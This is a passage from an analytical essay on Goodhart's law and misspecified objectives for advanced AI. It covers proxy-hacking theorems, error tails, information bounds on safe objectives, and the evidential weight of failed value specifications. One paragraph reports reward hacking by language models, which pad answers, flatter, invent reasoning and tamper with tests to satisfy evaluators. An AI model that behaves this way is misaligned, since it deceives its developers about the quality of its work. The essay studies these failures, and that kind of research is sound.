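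Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Bostrom and others had argued that even slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic, because powerful systems tend to seek more power, but Skalse and colleagues note that nobody had rigorously established this.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy counts as hackable only if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the proxy with 0.9 for the kitchen is not hackable, and the universal theorem no longer applies.

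### Random errors and their tails

The theorems so far don't say how likely a proxy's errors are. Thomas and Kwa treat the error as random, writing the proxy as

U = V + X,

where V is true value and X is an error independent of it. Knowing how good an outcome is therefore gives no hint of how badly the proxy misjudges it. They represent optimization as selection, keeping only the outcomes that score at least t and then raising t. What matters is the average true value of the outcomes that remain.

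Whether extreme optimization breaks an imperfect objective depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme values are very rare. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least five above it. A very high total of true value and error therefore most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. If true value has no upper limit, its average among the selected outcomes rises without limit as the total required for selection rises. Thomas and Kwa prove this for any error whose tail is thinner than an exponential curve, including errors with a fixed maximum size.

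When errors are heavy-tailed, however, enormous errors are not much rarer than large ones, so a very high total usually comes from one enormous component instead of two fairly large ones. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, that component is almost always the error. As t rises, the average true value of the selected outcomes therefore eventually falls back to the average over all outcomes.

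El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that even mild selection can make a proxy unsafe. Their rule of thumb for errors that follow a heavy-tailed power law is that even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal becomes unsafe if people keep less than the top 14 percent of options. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until people select about one option in 50 billion. Two proxies could therefore look equally accurate in ordinary use but tolerate very different amounts of selection.

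The result may be good even when a proxy stops being informative. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, true value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution. True value eventually levels off as selection gets stronger, but if the average error is 0.01, it levels off at about 0.99.

Thomas and Kwa call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic". A reader objected that ending up where you started isn't so bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that they were alluding to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model forgets an old task while learning a new one. They added that with a very capable system, ending up at the starting point might mean putting the world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

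Carlsmith's informal statement of extremal Goodhart has the same consequence. Once the correlation between score and true value has broken down, the expected value of the highest-scoring option is that of one picked at random from everything the machine could do. How bad that is depends on the range of options. A random plan from a human planning department might be mediocre, but a random arrangement of the matter in the solar system would contain no people.

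These results support only the claim that extreme optimization breaks some imperfect objectives. Random errors ruin some proxies and leave others useful, depending on how heavy the tails of the errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested several reward models used to train language models and found their errors consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but tests on the outputs of existing systems cannot establish how large the errors become on outcomes that only a superintelligence could produce.

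### When the errors are not random

The bigger weakness of this model is its assumption that errors are independent of true value. Another reader of the post gave the example of smiles on human-looking faces, which usually indicate happy humans, but not in a world with far more lifeless imitations of humans than real ones. The proxy's error there depends on what the world contains. Thomas and Kwa assumed independence because they had set out to study regressional Goodhart. In their reply about the word "catastrophic", they said they considered extremal Goodhart more important overall.

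Without independence, light tails no longer guarantee a good result. In a counterexample from the same discussion, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 2, and independent of true value, stronger selection keeps improving the outcome. Now suppose the proxy becomes perfectly accurate about every outcome more than one standard deviation from the average, good or bad, and keeps its old errors for the rest. Removing those errors makes the proxy a much worse target, because the highest scores now go overwhelmingly to ordinary outcomes that it overrates. True value then levels off at about 1, however strong the selection. The comment puts the limit at 0, but the arithmetic gives 1 because the best of the ordinary outcomes need the least error to reach a high score.

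El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting for ever higher proxy scores drives expected true value toward minus infinity. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of true value, so it looks equally reliable for good and bad outcomes. But its rare, enormous errors are most common among the worst outcomes, so the highest scores go to terrible outcomes that the proxy greatly overestimates. The standard examples seem closer to this case than to independent noise, since a machine can often make people smile more reliably by doing something terrible to them.

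Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four cases by what happens as the proxy score approaches its maximum:

| Case | Correlation between proxy and true value among the top scores | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
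| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The 2025 definition of "strong" is more demanding than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's because it requires that maximizing the proxy produce the worst possible result. They required only a negative correlation among the top scores, which can happen when true value is merely falling back from a peak toward its average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases in which errors depend on true value. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal, and true value varies more than the error does. Let A be the variance of true value, B the variance of the error and C their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. When the proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, expected true value is roughly

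m × (A + C) / (A + B + 2C).

Because A is larger than B, this is always a positive multiple of m, so true value keeps rising and the case is benign. With A = 1, B = 0.25 and C = 0, for example, true value rises by 0.8 for each extra point of proxy score. The correlation among the top scores still falls toward zero, so someone who looked only at that correlation might wrongly conclude that the proxy had become useless.

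In the second case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where true value is smallest. Expected true value then falls to zero, its minimum, at a rate of roughly 1/m^(s−1), where s is higher when the errors have a lighter tail. At m = 100, expected true value is about 1 in 10,000 for s = 3 and 1 in 1,000,000 for s = 4. Lighter tails make the outcome worse here, the reverse of what the results for independent errors would suggest, because with a lighter tail an enormous error occurs only when true value is extremely low.

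The two cases show that dependent errors can be harmless or disastrous, which again supports the view that extreme optimization breaks some imperfect objectives but not all. Each case covers only one family of distributions, which Majka and El-Mhamdi chose partly because they could solve it, and they leave open the case where both true value and error are heavy-tailed.

### Is the strong case the default?

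In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for an answer close to "most imperfect objectives". They say that developers cannot write their true goal as a formula and that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even the written objective, so there will always be a gap between what the developers want and what the system pursues. They argue that avoiding the strong case requires this gap to have a thinner tail than true value. They think this is unlikely for a general-purpose system, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default under continued optimization, and that developers should limit optimization because they can't tell in advance where the proxy will break.

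They acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. They argue that extending the results to general-purpose AI is plausible, but parts of that argument are weak. Being unsure about the tail of the gap doesn't establish that it is heavy. True value might also have a heavy tail, if the best futures are vastly better than ordinary ones. And the counterexample with normal distributions shows that comparing the tails doesn't determine the outcome when errors are dependent.

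The point about unconstrained dimensions is stronger and doesn't depend on the theory of tails. If an objective ignores many things that people care about, and a machine can gain even slightly by sacrificing them, it will. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem works the same way. This argument makes the strong case plausible for objectives with large omissions, including most of the standard failed ones. It leaves open how much harm the remaining errors would do in a long specification that mentions nearly everything.

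Experiments on existing systems don't establish how often optimization breaks an imperfect objective either. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who designed faulty proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Nine settings are too few to support a general rate, and the researchers chose proxies they suspected would fail. Even so, they found no reward hacking in the other four settings.

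*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer work, reports that strong optimization pushes language models toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores become unreliable. The models produce padded answers, flattery or invented reasoning that scores as well as a valid proof. According to the survey, this rarely looks like total failure. More often, a model learns to satisfy the evaluator without doing what its developers wanted, and more capable models working as agents may tamper with the tests themselves. This is good evidence that extremal Goodhart is common in practice, but most of these failures are far from the worst possible outcome.

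For the same reason, *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as a separate hypothesis. It observes that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, did not address which models would be informative about that hypothesis. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, utility can fall as far as the minimum levels allow, but the modeler chooses those levels. Whether a real machine would sacrifice people's lives depends on what it could gain by doing so, and no theorem about abstract attributes can establish that.

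A claim about "most" objectives also requires a way of counting them. A randomly generated objective would almost certainly be terrible, but people don't write objectives at random, and they would reject any whose faults they noticed. None of these theorems gives the probability that a careful group would write an objective whose highest-scoring outcome was acceptable. A theorem by Marklund and colleagues instead concerns how many bits of information such an objective would need.

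## How much information a safe objective would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to formalize the worry behind the failed objectives. They prove that, under certain conditions, an objective that keeps a highly capable AI safe must contain a minimum number of bits of information about what its designer wants. They accept that designers can usually fix a failure once they notice it, and that most known cases of AIs exploiting a flawed objective did little harm. But the theorem covers every objective with too few bits, including those learned from data. How much it proves depends on how large the minimum is and whether the conditions are realistic.

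### Counting bits

As before, let V be true value and U the proxy that the AI maximizes. Their mutual information, I(V;U), is the average number of bits that knowing U reveals about V:

I(V;U) = Σ P(v, u) × log₂ [ P(v, u) / (P(v) × P(u)) ],

with the sum running over all the pairs of value functions and proxies that could occur. Suppose a designer's values are equally likely to be any of eight functions. A proxy that identifies the right one carries 3 bits about them. A proxy that only narrows them down to four carries 1 bit, and one chosen without regard to the designer's values carries none.

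If the designer conveys their values in a message of k bits, a proxy built from that message can carry at most k bits about them. Any minimum on the mutual information between the proxy and the values is therefore also a minimum on the message's length. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a description regardless of what it describes, so a huge program written with no regard for human values can have high complexity while carrying no information about them.

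### Useless robots and misguided ones

The theorem's definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the best average true value that any uninformed policy can achieve. An uninformed policy is a way of acting chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's values. Marklund and colleagues call this baseline the "contemporary value", because such a policy leaves the world much as it was before the AI arrived. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there.

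The other baseline is the result of an uninformed reward. A superintelligent robot understands its environment perfectly but maximizes a function unrelated to anyone's values, such as the output of an untrained network that scores camera images. It might rearrange the world beyond recognition to obtain the highest-scoring images. The best average true value of any such objective is called the "primordial value". Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, far below the contemporary value, so in their model a robot with such an objective is dangerous only if it is competent.

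They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, t, which can lie anywhere between a lower limit, b, and the contemporary value. b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results used to calculate it. For example, if the primordial value is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.02, b is 0.01.

This leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the threshold. If the contemporary value is 0.8 and someone sets the threshold at 0.79, a result of 0.78 counts as a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same team, addresses this problem. It points out that a robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but few people would call that catastrophic. The paper instead grades the loss on a scale that runs from the value of the world with no AI down to the "orthogonal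 value", which is the value of a very simple random course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, such a course of events might mean filling the map with random blocks where players had built a city. In a small worked example, the two values are 7.8 and 0, so an AI that scores 3.9 has destroyed half of the value people had.

They also call their earlier use of an unrelated goal as a baseline "problematic" because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. The theorem uses that baseline.

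### A plan for outcomes that may be impossible

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an AI that understands its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 has three conditions:

- The AI's average true value is at least t.
- The range of results the AI can bring about is independent of what the designer values.
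- The values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

If all three hold, then

I(V;U) ≥ (1/p) × D(t‖b),

where

D(t‖b) = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂[(1 − t)/(1 − b)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. Here it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

The factor 1/p is the more original part. A designer can't rely on describing one good future in detail instead of stating all their values, because they have to write the objective before they know what the AI will be able to do, and that future may turn out to be impossible. The AI will then choose the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, and the designer may have told it nothing useful about that one. The objective therefore has to include a long list of safe outcomes, ranked by preference, as fallbacks. If each has a one in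 1,000 chance of being attainable, the AI will have to go through 1,000 of them on average to find one it can bring about.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case by sorting all the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest within each group has to be good in most of the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer has to provide information about each group separately, averaging at least D bits per group.

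### From 0.3 gigabytes to a billion terabytes

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, b is 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome has only a one in a billion chance of being attainable. Then

D(0.5‖0.01) = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.3 bits.

Multiplying by a billion gives 2.3 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure. They imagine an AI that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of records. A billion one-terabyte records would be more than three trillion times as large as the 0.3 gigabytes above.

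Both calculations can use the same attainability, so the difference comes entirely from D. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and varies the other two numbers.

| Attainability, p | Lower limit, b | D, in bits | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 9.0 | 1.1 gigabytes |
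| 1 in a billion | 2^(−16 trillion) | 8 trillion | 1 billion terabytes |

D rises very slowly as b falls. D reaches a terabyte only when b has almost five trillion zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit.

The terabytes come from the length of a complete record, but D depends on how rare the safe records are. If one record in 100 were safe, about 7 bits would be enough to pick one out, however long each record was. Safe records might be as rare as the last row requires, because almost every possible string of a trillion bytes is meaningless noise. But a short rule could exclude the noise, for example by requiring the record to look like an ordinary log. The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule, because it assumes the values of different records have no pattern.

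The two figures support different conclusions. A minimum of 0.3 gigabytes would establish (b), the claim that every short, hand-written objective fails, at least as a statement about averages. It would not establish (c), which covers specifications of any length. Grace's hundred people had 20 million hours to describe human values, so they could produce 0.3 gigabytes by writing about 15 bytes of new information an hour. That is about 20 words, since English text carries roughly one bit per letter. A billion terabytes would require 50 terabytes an hour, which would make (c) true for all practical purposes.

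### Outcomes that resemble each other

The least realistic condition is that outcomes have independent values. Under this condition, an AI that learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the value of any other blackout. Real objectives rely heavily on similarities between outcomes. Chess has more positions than anyone could list, but Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give it as a case where people can write an exact objective: 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing one and 0 for the rest.

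Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and partly address it in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The AI knows the division, so once it learns the value of one outcome, it knows the value of every outcome in that cell. The formula stays the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

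This can greatly change the result. Suppose one cell contains every future in which an electricity grid keeps running, and a capable AI has a 90 percent chance of reaching some future in that cell. The minimum is then 2.6 bits, as in the first row of the table, even if each specific future is almost impossible to bring about.

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless think that generalization is unlikely to help much. They consider a world where each way of acting leads to exactly one outcome, and they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so grouping the outcomes gains nothing.

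The second assumption is hard to accept. Two equally good records may differ only in which of two customers wrote to the company first, and the customers' behavior may make only one of them possible. If a cell contains a billion outcomes, and each independently has a one in a billion chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent. The minimum then falls from 0.3 gigabytes to less than 4 bits. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, but nobody has measured where. The theorem therefore gives no reliable figure for an objective that people or machines could apply to new cases by analogy.

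The condition that attainable results are independent of human values is also doubtful. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues observe that much of what people want can be inferred from the present state of the world, partly because people have shaped it and partly because they evolved in it. For example, people need oxygen, and Earth has plenty. If futures resembling the present are easier to reach than others, a capable AI's options will include more good outcomes than the theorem assumes. This matters less for a superintelligence that could reach almost any future.

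### Fixed scores for outcomes

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment, which is why the contingency plan has to be so long. An AI that could ask questions later would need to learn only about the outcomes that turned out to be possible. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked whether he meant food as well. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on AIs that keep learning what their designers want, though they do not establish when this would prevent a catastrophe.

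The theorem thus applies to fixed objectives but not revisable ones, whether they come from direct specification or indirect normativity. It covers the frozen scoring model that Barnett's critics debated, and it would cover the results of a procedure like coherent extrapolated volition if they were stored as a permanent scoring function. It doesn't cover a list of values that people wrote by hand and could still revise while the AI was running.

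The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that score the AI's actions directly, as when developers train an AI to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues call these objectives "deontological" and call those that score only outcomes "consequentialist". No similar theorem could cover every deontological objective, because an AI that does nothing is safe in their model. An objective that rewarded inaction would be safe without containing any information about human values.

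Such an AI would also be useless. The great promise of superintelligence is doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. Marklund and colleagues focus on outcomes for this reason, because an objective can reward a cure without describing the method. But direct specification includes rules as well as goals, so the theorem could not establish (c) even if all its conditions held.

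### Enough bits in the wrong places

Even where the theorem applies, an objective with more than the minimum information can lead to disaster. Van Roy gives an example in which an AI can earn a large reward only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate step, then has to wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the reward is 20 points, the step is worth −1 and the wait lasts 100 rounds. The designer knows the step is useful, so the proxy awards it 1 point instead of −1. The AI can then score 1 point a round by staying at that step forever, compared with about 0.2 for repeatedly pursuing the reward. If it stays, the designer gets −1 a round, the worst possible average, even though the proxy is wrong only about that step.

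Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers trained an AI on people's choices between short stretches of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the AI got stuck at the top of the ladder.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single error in an objective can be enough to cause the worst outcome. In its model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, there is always a proxy objective that is wrong about only one state and leads a maximizer to the worst state. In the paper's example, two railway switches have four possible settings. The proxy scores three correctly but gives 1.0 to the setting that makes two trains crash, which people value at 0. If people do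 consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also be wrong about all of those, so more errors are needed to cause a catastrophe.

This shows that a disastrous proxy exists, but not that anyone is likely to write it. Cross and colleagues also count a proxy's errors and ignore their size. The score for the crash is wrong by the full length of the scale, whereas a proxy whose errors were all small would still be safe to maximize. Marklund and colleagues' result limits how well a method of writing objectives can do on average across all the values a designer might have, so a particular short objective could still succeed by luck.

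### Does the theorem derive the complexity of value?

The theorem assumes the complexity of value. Marklund and colleagues start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, and they express it mathematically by assuming that outcomes have independent values. If each outcome's value is a separate random draw, the only full description is essentially a table of all the values. This table can be infinite, because the theorem allows infinitely many outcomes. Yudkowsky's thesis is weaker, since he expects the complexity of human values to be large but finite.

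The theorem's actual conclusion is closer to the fragility of value. With b at 0.01 and attainability at one in a billion, an objective that carried a million bits about its designer's values could achieve an average true value of at most about 0.014, barely better than one that carried none. The theorem therefore shows that a maximizer with partial knowledge of values will do very badly if those values have no useful patterns, but it gives no reason to believe that they have none.

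In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues assume that people could in principle specify their own preferences, given enough time. The probabilities in that paper describe the uncertainty of a designer who has not yet done so. If the theorem's probabilities mean the same thing, its bits measure how much of the specifying remains to be done, and an adequate specification exists even if nobody could finish writing it.

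### What fits in a genome

A finite brain produces each person's values, so those values contain a finite amount of information. In this model, a proxy identical to true value is always safe, because maximizing it does at least as well as any uninformed policy. A safe objective therefore never needs more information than the values contain. If a calculation gives a larger minimum, at least one of its premises must be false.

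*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a LessWrong post, uses the size of the human genome as a rough upper limit on the complexity of human values. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, which comes to 750 megabytes. The post suggests that even this may be one or two orders of magnitude too high, partly because most possible sequences would never produce an organism that reproduced successfully. That would lower the limit to between 7.5 and 75 megabytes. The worked figure of 0.3 gigabytes is below the first limit but above the second, and a billion terabytes is more than a trillion times either limit.

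But a limit based on the genome alone leaves out the effects of learning, culture and personal history. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes build fairly simple learning machinery, which then produces people's values. According to *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), the concepts in which people hold their values come mainly from culture and personal history.

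*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) adds the relevant information that enters the brain after conception and still describes the total as modest. A deliberately generous upper estimate is about 800 terabytes, assuming that 10 million bits a second reach a person's brain for 16 hours a day over 30 years. Most of that would have nothing to do with values, and even the full amount is less than a millionth of a billion terabytes. The largest reading of the theorem therefore cannot be right for a single designer.

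The limit doesn't show that anyone could write the values down. A short description may take far too much computing to unpack, as with Arbital's program that re-runs evolution, and *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* concedes that an AI would need the values in a form it could use. Designers can store a person's genome on a memory stick, but they can't tell from it whether that person would mind repeating the same wonderful day forever.

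## Are the failed objectives a fair sample?

Twenty failed objectives might be good evidence about untested objectives, including ones that a careful team might spend years writing. A poll of a thousand voters can likewise predict an election if the pollsters choose the voters fairly. Whether the failed objectives are good evidence depends on how people chose them and on whether anyone would have published a success.

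### Where the examples came from

Few of the standard examples were serious proposals for a superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm took most of theirs from moral philosophy, where theories are about how people should act. Asimov invented his laws for science fiction. Bostrom imagined the designers who keep patching an objective about smiles.

Sotala says the examples were chosen for their audience. When people first hear that advanced AI might be dangerous, many ask why it couldn't just follow Asimov's laws, or reply that morality is about making people happy, which sounds simple. The examples are a good answer to those suggestions. Sotala argues that AI researchers need the lesson less, because they should already know that hardly any interesting concept fits into a short English sentence. If he is right, the examples may be a fair sample of people's first ideas, but a team that worked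 on the problem for years would discard those ideas at the start.

Some more developed ideas went untested. Muehlhauser and Helm also reject machines that learn their principles from examples, but these are the thirteen moral theories that they had no space to test:

- rule, motive, two-level and welfarist utilitarianism
- virtue, Kantian and global consequentialism
- prioritarianism, perfectionism and contractarianism
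- virtue theories, Kantian deontology and W. D. Ross's prima facie duties

Several of these would probably fail in familiar ways. Prioritarianism, for example, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, but a machine would need a definition of "benefit". If the definition is pleasure, the machine could pursue its objective by drugging people, starting with the most miserable. Ross's theory is harder to dismiss by analogy. It lists several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and leaves people to judge which matters most in each case.

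Two of the thirteen already had supporters in machine ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm cite one 2006 paper that proposes a Kantian machine and another that supports Ross's duties. In a footnote, they predict that the Kantian machine would fail because it would be literal and powerful, but they don't work through a case. Their survey therefore treats "maximize pleasure" in much more detail than some designs that specialists had published.

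### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard's plan for machines that learn to recognize human happiness and then value it is the best-known exception, because he proposed it seriously. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's approach because laws are always ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also warned against reducing machines' values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. Even in this short magazine column, which summarized a draft of his book, his proposal was more careful than "make people smile".

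Yudkowsky attacked the idea on a mailing list two years later. Hibbard's email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes his prediction that "euphoride", presumably a happiness drug, would satisfy the machine, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard answered that any truly intelligent machine would learn that happiness goes with family life, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values in terms of things a machine can observe. Another participant, Durant Schoon (2003), asked why the machine's values would develop this way and what would make them develop in the right direction.

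In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He explained in his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people, but most of those who had made similar proposals had done so in conversation or on email lists. He therefore looked through Hibbard's articles for a quotation that expressed the idea. This is a reasonable way to find an illustration, and published proposals are probably better than the average email. But Yudkowsky was looking for a mistake he already had in mind, so the case was not chosen at random.

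In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth when he predicted a galaxy of tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered the objection that a superintelligence would know better by saying that a galaxy-sized network would make the same "mistake" if it had the same training examples. Nobody would have corrected the machine for counting tiny smiley faces as smiles, because it couldn't make them while it was weak.

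In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his proposal was unsafe because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the critics' most famous prediction, about smiley faces, was wrong, though he now considered it moot. The error he admitted is close to the prediction about euphoride and to Muehlhauser and Helm's story of people rewired to enjoy lying on the ground. So the critics were right that the proposal would fail and partly right about how.

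### What twenty failures are worth

Suppose there are only two possibilities: every objective that people could write fails, or one in ten is safe. Before seeing any examples, you consider them equally likely. You then draw twenty objectives at random, and all of them fail. This was certain to happen if every objective fails, but had a chance of only 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, if one in ten is safe. By Bayes' rule,

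P(all fail | twenty failures) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^20) ≈ 0.89.

If twenty fairly sampled objectives all fail, the probability that every direct value specification fails rises from 50 to 89 percent. This figure depends heavily on the rival hypothesis and on how critics found the examples.

| Rival to "all fail" | How critics chose the twenty | Chance of twenty failures if the rival is true | New probability of "all fail" |
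|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten is safe | At random | 12% | 89% |
| One in ten is safe | Ten at random, ten because they fail | 35% | 74% |
| One in ten is safe | At random, but as variants of only four ideas | 66% | 60% |
| One in a thousand is safe | At random | 98% | 50.5% |
| Either | All because they fail | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows extreme selection bias. A critic who collects only failures will find twenty whether or not safe objectives exist, so the collection is no evidence either way. The third row is for the case where variants of one idea succeed or fail together. Electrodes, drugs and digital copies in bliss all come from objectives about pleasure or happiness, so they should count as closer to one failure than three. If Hibbard's proposal were a fair draw, its failure alone would raise the probability of "all fail" from 50 to about 53 percent.

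If only one objective in a thousand is safe, it would take about 2,100 failures from a fair sample to reach 89 percent. Designers might still succeed in that case, because they need only one safe objective, but they would have difficulty recognizing it.

A fair sample is also much better evidence about the next objective than about all of them. Suppose you start by treating every share of safe objectives, from none to all, as equally likely. After a fair sample of twenty objectives that all fail, the chance that the next one fails is 21/22, or about 95 percent. But the chance that the next thousand all fail is 21/1,021, or about 2 percent. Conclusion (b), that every short, hand-written objective fails, covers far more than a thousand objectives.

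### A search without a find

Selection by critics can't explain why nobody has announced an objective that experts accept as safe for a superintelligence. Anybody who had written one would have had good reason to announce it, so the absence of such an announcement is a different kind of evidence from the failed examples.

Philosophers of science have worked out when such an absence counts as evidence. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines whether a theory is more likely to be adequate if scientists have looked hard for a rival and found none. An adequate theory agrees with all observations, past and future. From the 1980s, for example, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, although they put no particular trust in any detailed version of it.

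They prove that it does, given five assumptions:

1. Once you know how many rivals exist, the fruitless search is no further evidence about the theory.
2. The number of rivals is independent of everything else that affects the search, such as the difficulty of the problem and the cleverness of the scientists.
3. More rivals never make a fruitless search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
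4. More rivals never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes the theory more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes a fruitless search more likely.

The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they aren't certain of it.

When the proof is applied here, the "theory" is that people could not write any safe direct specification, and its rivals are the safe specifications they could write. If the assumptions hold, failing to find a safe specification makes the theory more likely. The second assumption is doubtful, because if human values are very complex, safe specifications may be rare and hard to find. But the general direction of the argument seems right.

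A fruitless search raises the probability that no safe specification exists, but the increase is limited because the search may also have failed because the problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a safe specification exists and, independently, a 50 percent chance that the problem is hard. If a safe specification exists, searchers miss it 20 percent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time when it is hard. After a fruitless search, the probability that none exists rises to about 65 percent, and the probability that the problem is hard rises to about 61 percent. If the search was so slight that it would miss a safe specification 95 percent of the time whether the problem was easy or hard, the probability that none exists rises only to about 51 percent.

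Dawid and colleagues have in mind a long, energetic search. Cryptographers come much closer to this than writers on AI risk, because they attack one another's ciphers for years before trusting them. The people who took the failed objectives most seriously soon recommended indirect methods, so they had little reason to keep looking for a direct one.

*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) also considers the possibility that scientists have not been diligent or clever enough to find rivals. It proposes looking at the field's track record. A new theory without known rivals deserves more trust if earlier theories in the field also had none and then made successful predictions. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the no-alternatives argument matters only for people who start with implausible beliefs about the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives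 Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful research field.

Value specification has no comparable successes. Dawid and colleagues think this limits the use of their argument in philosophy, where theories have no record of empirical tests and nobody can measure how much evidence a fruitless search provides.

*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) makes a more basic objection. A theory left without rivals is only as convincing as the criteria used to eliminate them, and those criteria often go unexamined. Here, critics eliminated each objective by imagining what a machine would do with it.

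### Verdicts on imaginary machines

Nobody has given any of these objectives to a superintelligence, so the failures in the calculations above are predictions. If critics would wrongly predict failure for half of all safe objectives, twenty predicted failures from a fair sample raise the probability that all objectives fail to only 74 percent, when the alternative is that one in ten is safe. If critics would predict failure for every objective, safe or not, their predictions provide no evidence either way.

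Some verdicts are much more reliable than others. "Minimize human suffering" gives a perfect score to a world with no humans, and anyone can check that without knowing how the machine works. The only doubt is whether a machine could and would bring that world about. Hibbard and Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued about how a recognition system that had not been built would score hypothetical objects, and neither could calculate the answer.

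A vague objective can also mislead critics, because they have to make it precise before they can test it, and a critic looking for a disaster may choose a definition that leads to one. Muehlhauser and Helm's tests of pleasure depend on definitions in terms of brain activity and reward signals, which a defender of pleasure could replace. The replacement might fail too, but showing that would require another test.

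### From lists to rates

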